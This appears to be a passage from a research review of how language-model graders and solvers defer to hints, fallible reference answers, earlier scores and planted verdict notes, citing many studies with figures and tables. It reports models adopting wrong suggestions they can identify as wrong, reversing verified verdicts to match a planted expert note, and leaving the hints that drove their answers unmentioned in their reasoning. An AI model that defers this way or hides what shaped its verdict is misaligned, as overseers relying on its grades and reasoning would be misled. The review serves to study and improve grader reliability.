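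Explicit warnings cut the effect of a hint by roughly half. The researchers put the professor's or dog's hint inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer web page. Some prompts also said that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. With this warning, the professor's shift fell from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma, and the dog's fell from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma. A developer who adds such a warning to a grader's prompt should probably expect the grader to defer to hints less, but still to some extent. A grader would need the warning to weaken wrong hints more than correct ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

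### A possible origin in reward training

Guo and colleagues propose that reward training could produce this behaviour. Suppose a developer gives a model a reward R whenever it picks the hinted option and charges a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy under that objective raises the hinted option's log-odds by R/β and preserves the ratios among the others. This resembles the pattern in the experiments, but it compares two models on one prompt. The experiments compare two prompts on one model. The researchers connect the two with an identity:

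shift = A + B − C

Here A is how far the hint moves the starting model's answer, B is how far training moves the answer on the hinted prompt, and C is how far training moves it on the unhinted prompt. If A is 0.5, B is 1.7 and C is 0.3, the final shift is 0.5 + 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.9.

The researchers could not measure these terms in Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3 because they had no checkpoints from training, so they trained a very small transformer on 800 artificial questions with hints from two sources. One source was right 47.5% of the time, which is worth 1 in log-odds when there are four options, and the other gave random hints. The model first learned to respond to each source roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either one. It came to follow the random source too, though it still gave the informative one more weight. The average shift was again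 roughly constant across the middle range of starting probabilities.

The unhinted answers also drifted, even though this stage of training included no unhinted prompts. That drift explains much of the shared susceptibility in the small model. The correlation between its responses to the two sources fell from about 0.80 to 0.32 once the researchers removed the effect of C.

So a reward for following hints is enough to produce this pattern, but the experiment gives no evidence that the real models acquired it that way. The researchers chose the checkpoint they analysed because its curves resembled those of the language models, and each of the experiment's two versions used a single training run. The models may also have picked up the habit before reward training. People who volunteer an answer in writing are often right, and a model could learn that from pretraining text alone. Base models,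 which have had no instruction tuning, also give way to wrong suggestions. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found that, on identical items, base models abandoned a right answer 23.3% of the time and their instruction-tuned versions 16.3%.

### Whether larger models weigh hints better

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the right answer and one plausible wrong one, and the prompt pushed the wrong one in various ways. The researchers kept only questions on which the model preferred the right answer unaided and produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts. A model switches to the wrong answer if the push is larger than the model's initial margin, which is the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. A low rate of switching can therefore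 result from a large margin or a small push.

The models flipped 55% of their answers when an expert endorsed an answer and 46% when a random person did. They flipped 17% when the user gave an opinion but was very unsure of it, and 47% when the user was very sure. When the prompt mentioned who the user was but endorsed no answer, they flipped fewer than 1%. So the models respond to how much confidence a source expresses, though they gave a random person nearly as much weight as an expert.

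Larger instruction-tuned models switched less often. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median margin grew by 7.68 in log-odds, while the push shrank by only 1.44. In base models, the margin grew by 2.88 and the push grew slightly. Instruction tuning made models more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. All but one of the exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

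Larger models therefore do better mostly because they are more confident in the right answer. That confidence offers little protection on questions where a strong model is unsure, which is where a weak label is most useful. The test also can't detect under-deference. Every suggestion was wrong and every model could answer correctly without it, so a model that ignored all hints would have got a perfect score.

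Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give their own first opinions. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a wrong result from either the user or a tool such as a calculator. For 4 × 28 + 15, the prompt might give 137 instead of 127. The researchers then estimated how much of its initial preference between the two values the model kept. An ideal Bayesian keeps all of it, a weight of 1, and adds the new evidence. At a weight of 0.4, a model that initially favoured the right value by 95% to 5% acts as if it had started at 76% to 24%.

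| Model | Weight on own opinion, hint from user | Weight on own opinion, hint from tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Within each family, larger models mostly give their own answers more weight, but all of them still give those answers too little, especially when the competing answer comes from a tool. Size is not the only influence, because the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas differ a good deal. All nine models also accepted a wrong value more often after "my calculator showed" it than after "I believe the answer is", although the user wrote both sentences. A grader may therefore defer more to the same weak label if the prompt presents it as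 a tool's output.

These weights seem to conflict with the near-constant shift that Guo and colleagues found, which corresponds to a weight of about 1. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Kawada and Kellis read probabilities directly at the point where the model answers, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after open-ended reasoning. One study used arithmetic without answer options, and the other used four-option questions. Nobody appears to have run both measurements on the same models and questions.

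The arithmetic experiments also show how the same hint can help one model and harm another. When a model almost never solved a problem alone, a wrong suggestion close to the right answer raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. When it would have been right 76.3% of the time, a similar suggestion cut that to 22.4%. A source is worth consulting only if its accuracy exceeds

(accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong hint) / (accuracy after a correct hint − accuracy after a wrong hint)

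For example, if a correct hint raised the second model's accuracy to 95%, the source would have to be more than 74% accurate to be worth showing. This threshold depends on how the model reacts to hints, so it can be higher than the threshold for an ideal Bayesian, who on average never does worse with extra information. For five of the nine models, even a source that was always right would not have helped on a certain range of problems.

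Showing the hint every time was still a good policy overall. For a source that is 80% accurate and makes near misses, always showing the hint gave accuracy 0 to 9.5 percentage points lower than showing it only where it helps, while never showing it gave accuracy 18 to 35 points lower. These figures give equal weight to every level of difficulty between a 10% and a 90% chance of success without the hint. A strong grader working mostly on easy items would gain less.

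A strong model is especially likely to accept a weaker model's error if it tends to make the same error itself. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time and comparable wrong values 6.4% of the time. Some of this is reasonable, since a model should more readily accept an answer it already finds likely. But a weak model with similar failings will tend to suggest these same errors. When two different messages agreed, the second had less additional influence than the first, which may give some accidental protection against double counting.

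Models sometimes use a suggestion even when they can identify it as wrong. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles that required finding true or false values to satisfy a list of conditions, with an invalid solution in the prompt. The models adopted the invalid solution 93–100% of the time. When they were asked separately to check the same solutions, with room for working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3 32B rejected all of the solutions when checking them, but adopted all of them when solving the puzzles.

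More reasoning might make models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. On tasks from physics and molecular biology, ten of the twelve models wrote a median of at most 33 tokens of working, out of 4,096 allowed. Gemma 4 31B wrote more. It adopted wrong suggestions 93% of the time with no working, 45% in the third of cases with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. The model set the length of its own working, so the trend across lengths could partly reflect which problems it tended to check.

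Models that are better at resisting users' opinions do not necessarily update better in general. Atwell and colleagues asked models for an initial probability, the probability of some evidence if a claim was true and if it was false, and a final probability, then checked whether the final figure followed from the others. The root-mean-square error was 0.31 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 0.45 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, 0.26 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, 0.20 for GPT-4o mini and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The extra shift when an opinion came from the user rather than a third party fell much more steadily, from 1.16 in log-odds for the Llama to 0.07 for Haiku.

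The results of training the small Llama on its own most consistent answers suggest that one kind of deference can replace another. The extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards third parties rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total fell only to 0.78.

### Evidence from frontier models

The closest test on more capable models varies the quality of a source's evidence instead of its stated accuracy. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, three Claude 4.5 models and two open models, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a customer retention rate, then gave its own estimate. The researchers measured how far that estimate moved from the other sources towards one dissenter, on a scale from 0 to 1.

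A plausible description of the dissenter's method increased its influence, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample, added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet all four GPT and Claude models identified the impossible interval every time when they reviewed the claim alone. In the thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source substantial weight. The logic puzzles showed a similar mismatch between how models check a claim and how they use it.

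The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that this produced general scepticism instead of discernment, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. However, their figures for the strongest models seem to show some discernment. The checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the dissenter by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.04. For the two open models, the checklist increased reliance in both cases.

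More recent models also differ widely in how they respond to a description of a source. In the sycophancy experiments by Shapira and colleagues, calling a source trustworthy affected Claude Sonnet 5 much more than Claude Opus 5, but the prompts did not give the source's accuracy as a number, so there is no benchmark for how much either model should have changed. The nine-level test of Guo and colleagues would provide one, but it needs hundreds of answers per question, and they could not afford to run it on very large models. A frontier developer should be able to run a version with fewer levels and short answers.

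### How often hints change answers, and how often models mention them

Many studies simply count how often a model switches to a wrong hinted answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this for 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had given it before, and another presented it as stolen from the official key. Averaged over the six kinds, the share of runs with a switch ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

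Neither size nor ability explains the ranking well. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, switched in 41.2% of runs, while OLMo-3-7B-Think, the smallest and least accurate of the twelve models, switched in 26.3%. A high rate is not always a sign of poor judgement. A stolen answer key, if genuine, is almost perfect evidence, so following it may be a sensible way to weigh the source even if the developer would prefer that the model refused.

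Correct hints are just as important as wrong ones for measuring deference, but fewer studies include them. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash both correct and wrong hints on mathematics and logic problems that had no answer options. On the logic problems, correct hints raised Gemini's accuracy from 41% to 82%, while wrong ones lowered it by 6.8 percentage points. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, correct hints raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18% to 42%, and wrong ones lowered it by 2.7 points. The models apparently rejected many wrong hints, perhaps because they could try to check them. But on a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, wrong hints lowered Gemini's accuracy by 23.1 points, and correct ones raised it by 19. The experiments had only 100 problems per set, and the accuracy figures leave out answers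 in the wrong format, which were common for Gemini on AIME.

Models often don't mention the hints they use, so an operator can't rely on a grader's reasoning to show when a weak label determined the grade. Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in cases where the answer had switched. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

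These rates depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which began with keyword matching, gave a rate of 97.3% for acknowledging the professor. It probably counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge looked for reasoning that depended on the hint. The wording of hints may matter too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), used less explicit hints and found 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

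The difference between reasoning traces and final answers is even larger. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and never in an answer. Marioriyad and colleagues found that acknowledgment also depends on the form of the hint. GPT-4o and Gemini often acknowledged fewer than 10% of correct hints that stated the answer directly, but on two of the mathematics sets they acknowledged more than 80% of correct hints that gave it as a sum to work out. Someone who wants to know whether a label influenced a grade should therefore run the grader with and without the label.

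A model could in principle easily avoid some of the influences it doesn't mention. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models navigate maps with the full layout and all rewards visible, so the models didn't need advice. Misleading advice still made them fail more often than no advice did. Command A's success rate fell by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 13.54.

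### Wrong labels in worked examples

A prompt can also include a weak model's labels as worked examples, placed before a new item for the strong model to label. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels in such examples, so that positive film reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. Large models followed the reversed labels more than small models did, which largely kept answering according to the usual meaning of the words.

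This is consistent with the finding that large models resist wrong hints, though the two results seem opposed. Reversing every example creates a new rule, which a capable model should learn. A weak model's errors are scattered among correct labels or concentrated on hard items, so a capable model should disregard them.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models' predictions almost always depend on the labels in the examples, but that models struggle to fully overcome preferences from pretraining and do not weigh all the examples equally. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) analysed simplified transformers mathematically. In this analysis, larger models use more features of the examples, including irrelevant ones, so noise distracts them more easily.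 If that holds for full-sized models, a stronger grader might need cleaner examples than a weaker one, even though it is better at rejecting a single wrong hint.

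## Experiments with graders shown a fallible reference, score or verdict

In the experiments with hints, a model answers a question itself, whereas a grader judges someone else's answer. The grader's prompt often includes a reference answer, a score from a previous round or the verdict of a first-pass check. Any of these can come from a weaker model and be wrong.

### Wrong reference answers

A reference answer is the answer a grader checks other answers against. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what graders do when the reference is false. The researchers took questions with short factual answers from four datasets and gave each question a second, false reference. GPT-4o then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching each reference. A grader should pass the answer that matches the reference in its prompt and fail the other, even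 when that reference is false. The researchers scored thirteen graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on whether they did this.

The researchers made false references in several ways. In a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, one reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" when the question asked what Iceland is made up of. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen graders judged it correct.

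Random swaps greatly reduced accuracy. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. With plausible swaps, they scored 77.1% and 78.8%. Larger models within a family were not reliably better than smaller ones, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

Graders with similar accuracy can behave quite differently. The table, again for SciQ, shows how often some of them passed each answer when a random swap had made the reference false. A grader that always followed the reference would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, while one that ignored the reference and always judged correctly would score 0% and 100%.

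| Grader | Passed the false answer, which matches the reference | Passed the true answer, which contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |

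GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen3 30B marked most answers of both kinds wrong, as if an answer had to match both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The small thinking version of Qwen3 marked most answers of both kinds correct, as if matching either were enough. GPT-5 graded almost entirely by the reference.

Lee and colleagues count departures from the reference as failures, which is right for many uses. Facts change after a model's training ends, and some tests use deliberately counterfactual answers, so a developer may need a grader that sticks to the reference. But if the reference is a weak model's guess, the developer wants the grader to override it when it is false. Measured against the truth, each grader's accuracy with false references is 100% minus its reported accuracy, because every expected verdict reverses. On the random SciQ swaps, the resulting accuracies are 64.9% for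 Qwen 2.5 72B, 63.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for GPT-5.

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the false answers but also 85.5% of the true ones, so its disobedience had little merit even by this standard. GPT-5 would reproduce nearly every error in its references. However, the prompt presented the reference as correct, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5 would treat one described as a weak model's guess.

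Several comparisons suggest that the graders resisted false references because of their own knowledge. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when the false reference was the grader's own wrong answer, so the graders were able to compare an answer with a reference. Losses were larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. A model that knows a lot about Dwayne Johnson can be sure that he did not play the Elephant Man, but it may know nothing that rules out an obscure actor. Losses were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

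An explicit instruction to judge only by the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the model explicitly overrode the reference with its own knowledge. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss slightly, from 22.0 points to 17.8. Models trained to reason at length followed the reference more closely than their ordinary versions, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on how a model learned to do it.

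Most graders followed the plausible swaps, which are more like a weak model's mistakes than the random swaps are. Across the four datasets, GPT-4.1 passed 76–90% of false answers that matched a plausible false reference, and Llama 3.3 70B passed 94–99%. Many graders did not follow absurd references, but that is little evidence that they would catch a weak model's ordinary errors.

### References that miss correct answers

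A correct reference can help graders separate right answers from wrong ones. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), a study of graders that see other agents' opinions, four small open models used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate answers known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, they averaged 4.90 and 1.60. A reference can also be true but incomplete, and a grader that relies on a list of references will tend to mark down a correct answer that the list omits.

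Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested graders with fallible references on open-ended factual questions. In their development data, 26 factually correct answers were labelled incorrect based on the references. Graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 out of 1, compared with 0.645 to 0.780 from graders that also saw externally retrieved facts. On a larger set of 624 answers, a pass/fail grader with only the references passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 right ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

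The errors are lopsided in the same way on fresh data. The researchers sampled 998 answers from an existing benchmark, had people fact-check 400 of them, and estimated that the benchmark's "correct" label was wrong about 4% of the time and its "incorrect" label about 30% of the time. Disagreement with a reference is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than agreement is that it is right.

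Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer contains a material factual error. If there is no match, it checks the answer against a short note of facts retrieved from Wikipedia, and if the note doesn't settle the question, it can use the grading model's own knowledge. The retrieval step uses only the question, so the answer can't influence which facts it finds.

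On the fresh answers, the pass/fail grader with references alone scored right answers 0.198 too low on average and wrong answers 0.027 too high. FactForm's errors were 0.082 and 0.073, which lowered the average of the two from 0.112 to 0.077. Without the note, the average was 0.087, still lower than for any grader with references alone, so letting the model use its own knowledge when the references didn't match seems to account for a good part of the gain. The gain may depend on the grading model. These results come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and with GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's average error was no lower than the simpler graders'.

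References that are complete and current need less correction. On answers that the benchmark labelled correct, the pass/fail grader had an average error of 0.192, compared with 0.244 for FactForm. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer.

Repeated grading doesn't remove an error caused by a gap in the reference, because each run repeats it. Feng and colleagues show how such errors can mislead a developer who is choosing a rule for when a model should withhold an answer. In their pilot, exact matching against the references marked 42% of correct answers wrong. At one common threshold, the rules chosen with these labels accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than using the model's stated confidence would have, while rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. The harm was much smaller on new questions, and the data could not rule out zero harm.

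Graders also need references most on questions they cannot answer themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references GPT-4 had written for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected these, added 160 business and finance questions with expert-written references, and had people mark 1,200 model responses as right or wrong.

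On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its score for agreement with the human markers was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with a reference it had written and 0.67 with one written by a person. On questions it had answered correctly, the scores were 0.46, 0.52 and 0.59. A reference that repeats the grader's own mistake adds almost nothing, as expected when errors are perfectly correlated. But GPT-4o made good use of human references on questions it had answered wrongly, so its resistance to absurd references doesn't mean that it will reject every reference that contradicts it.

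### Scores from an earlier round

Software that revises text in rounds often keeps the last score in the prompt for the next round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score influences the new one. They used one fixed answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers to be competent but not exceptional. Graders scored them from 0 to 5, and 4 or more counted as acceptance.

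The experiment had three conditions, with the same answer in each. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. A second prompt added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They chose scores below 4 because an accepted answer would not go through another round. Eight graders produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third prompt with the baseline. Cohen's d is the average change in score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

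| Grader | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
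| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for every grader, and for all but Llama 3.1 8B the 95% interval excluded zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had the largest falls, so capable models were not less affected. The fall was 0.047 points for code review and close to 0.3 for the other three types of task. The third prompt added an attempt number as well as a score, so it is unclear exactly how much of the fall came from the score.

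Some fall in scores may be reasonable, because the graders didn't know that the prior scores were random, and a low score for an earlier draft is some evidence about the revision. But then a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than one of 3.9. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 at baseline and 4.36 with a prior score, and the value of the prior score made almost no difference. This resembles the small response to stated accuracy that Guo and colleagues found with hints. On one of the summaries, though, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias, in which the score attached to a reference answer shifts the grader's score.

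Neither of the study's two remedies worked on numerical scores. Showing GPT-4.1 a prior score for that summary lowered its average score by 0.43. The drop grew to 0.63 when the prompt asked for an analysis of each criterion. With a warning to disregard prior scores, the drop was 0.46, although the warning did stop higher prior scores from producing higher new ones. The researchers tried the remedies on only one answer with one model, so the remedies may work better elsewhere.

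Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested real labels from a weaker model. A company used a classifier based on Llama 3 8B to sort marketing messages into three categories. On 441 messages that people had also labelled, the classifier was right 219 times (49.7%). GPT-4.1 classified the same messages with and without seeing the classifier's labels. On the 222 messages that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 was right 21.6% of the time without the label and 11.3% with it.

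The researchers took the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and replaced each label with a wrong one chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without that label. The warning did help here, and with it GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear benefit.

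### False verdicts and graders that can check

A grader with tools should need to rely less on anyone else's verdict, because it can query the database that an AI agent was supposed to update or run the tests that the agent's code was supposed to pass. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four such graders about 980 completed tasks from five datasets. Each grader judged each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note contradicting that verdict. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently determined that it met, or did not meet, the requirements.

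In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note, the grader confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. Given a note saying that the agent had failed, it ran similar checks and again found all 200 records, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the work with 70% confidence. If these figures are probabilities, the grader's confidence that the work was right fell from 99% to 30%. Only a source that is about 99.6% accurate would justify a shift that large.

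The table combines the results for all five datasets. The last column, calculated from the counts, shows how accurate a source would have to be for such notes to raise the grader's accuracy. The calculation assumes that the source is equally accurate on the tasks the grader gets right and the tasks it gets wrong, and that a note that agrees with the grader changes nothing.

| Grader | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned by a wrong note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a right note | Source accuracy needed |
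|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62% |

All four graders lost many correct verdicts. If an attacker added a note only where it would do harm, Claude Opus 4.7 would fall from the most accurate of the four to the least, at 47.0%. But every grader was more likely to accept a right note than a wrong one, so they could still tell them apart to some extent. On the same assumptions, a source that is right 75% of the time would raise each grader's accuracy by four to five points.

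This looks better than the study's figures for notes in both directions, in which Opus fell to 62.3% and Sonnet stayed at about 75%. The difference arises because the study's note always contradicted the grader, so it was right only when the grader was wrong, which was 24–30% of the time. A grader that followed such notes at all would probably become less accurate. A real weak grader would agree with the strong one most of the time.

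It would also share some of its mistakes, which would reduce the gain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader made 92 errors on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of them, compared with a baseline of 27.5%.

Brown and colleagues found that the wording of a note affected how many errors Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked in failed work. They showed Sonnet the work and a list of possible kinds of error, with a note asserting that the work contained those errors. They then measured how many errors Sonnet marked out of those it had not marked on its own.

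| Attributed source of the note | Share of remaining errors that Sonnet marked |
|---|---|
| A domain expert | 79.8% |
| A reviewer | 68.5% |
| No named source | 61.9% |
| An automated checker | 53.5% |
| An earlier language-model judge | 38.1% |

Sonnet thus gave less weight to another model than to a human expert, as it probably should, but it still gave the model considerable weight. More certain wording also increased the effect, which was 62.4% for a note from the automated checker with "definitely" and 21.9% for one with "possibly". The effect was 46–65% when the note asserted the errors, but only 22–24% when it was worded as a request to verify them. On the pass/fail task, a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across graders and datasets, while the expert's note overturned 31%.

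The note often misled graders even when they investigated. Three language models compared the runs with and without the note and classified the reasons for the harmful changes. In 75% of cases for Opus and 67% for Sonnet, the grader had reached the right conclusion and then reversed its verdict to match the note. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped checking early. In runs with more steps, both Claude models followed the note more often, while the open models followed it less often. Task difficulty may partly explain this, since harder tasks usually take more steps.

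A note can also prompt a useful check. In about a third of the cases where a correct note fixed a wrong verdict, the grader ran a decisive check it had previously skipped. In another 38%, it reconsidered evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it simply adopted the note's verdict.

The most effective remedy in the study was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, wrong notes overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but right notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. At these rates, for a grader that would get 75 of 100 items right alone, the warning is worth adding only if the source of the notes is less than about 68% accurate. If the source is right 75% of the time, the grader gains 2.3 items without the warning and 1.3 with it. If the source is right 60% of the time, the grader loses 0.9 items without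 the warning and gains 0.3 with it.

The other remedies had the same problem or had little effect. Instructions distilled from the grader's past runs reduced harmful changes to 8% and helpful ones to 13%. A checklist that required evidence for each criterion reduced them to 16% and 19%, respectively. A second pass that reviewed failing verdicts left them at 16% and 29%.

Seeing other agents' opinions can shift different graders' ratings in opposite directions. Guerra and colleagues had six graders rate the same answer with and without the views of six named people. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ones when all six were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse, perhaps because a mediocre answer looks worse beside six right ones and better beside six wrong ones. The analysis didn't record whether the rated answer agreed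 with the six people, so a change in rating doesn't show whether the grader followed them.

### Why graders reject some wrong signals and accept others

The researchers' choice of references partly explains why graders seem to resist wrong references and yield to wrong verdicts. GPT-4.1 passed most of the false answers that matched a plausible false reference, but it switched to a random wrong label on only 10% of the messages it had classified correctly. The prompt also presented the reference as the standard for grading and the label as background information. No experiment has given the same graders the same error in both forms.

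Prior knowledge explains the reference results well. Graders resisted references most when they knew the fact in question, and GPT-4o benefited most from human references on questions it had got wrong. Prior knowledge explains the behavior of tool-using graders less well. The grader in the database example deferred even though it had direct evidence that all 200 records were there, which is better evidence than a remembered fact.

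Ease of checking may protect some graders from being swayed by notes and prior scores, but it can't fully explain the results. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems with test suites that graders can run, wrong notes overturned only 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 12% of Qwen3's, but 37% of Opus's and 36% of GPT-OSS's. Prior scores affected code review least, but they affected factual questions as much as summaries, even though factual answers should be easier to check.

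The comparison between an expert and a language-model judge shows that the authority of the source matters when everything else stays the same. But authority can't explain why GPT-4o and other models rejected references, because a reference presented as the correct answer has more authority than a reviewer's note.

A wrong verdict may also be easier to justify than a wrong reference answer. To accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, a grader has to endorse a specific statement that contradicts its own knowledge. A note that some requirements are unmet contains no specific claim to refute, and a grader that looks for faults can usually find one. In one case, a grader confirmed that an agent had moved every file, then marked a requirement as unmet because some placements were "debatable". In another, it failed a research answer for citing a web page by name without a link, which it had accepted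 when there was no note.

This would also explain why false notes of failure did more harm than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. On web research tasks, false notes of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, while false notes of success overturned 14%. On SWE-Bench Verified, however, false notes of success did more harm, overturning 36% of correct verdicts compared with 21% for false notes of failure. Sonnet also accepted many notes that named particular kinds of error, although those notes concerned work that really had failed. Comparing vague and specific false notes on the same work would help settle the matter.

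### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have given a strong grader a weak grader's verdict along with a statement of how accurate the weak grader is. Three studies come closest. Guo and colleagues varied the stated accuracy, but used invented hints on exam questions. Brown and colleagues attributed some notes to an earlier language-model judge, but wrote the notes themselves and gave no accuracy. The test with marketing messages used a weaker model's real mistakes, but didn't state how accurate that model was.

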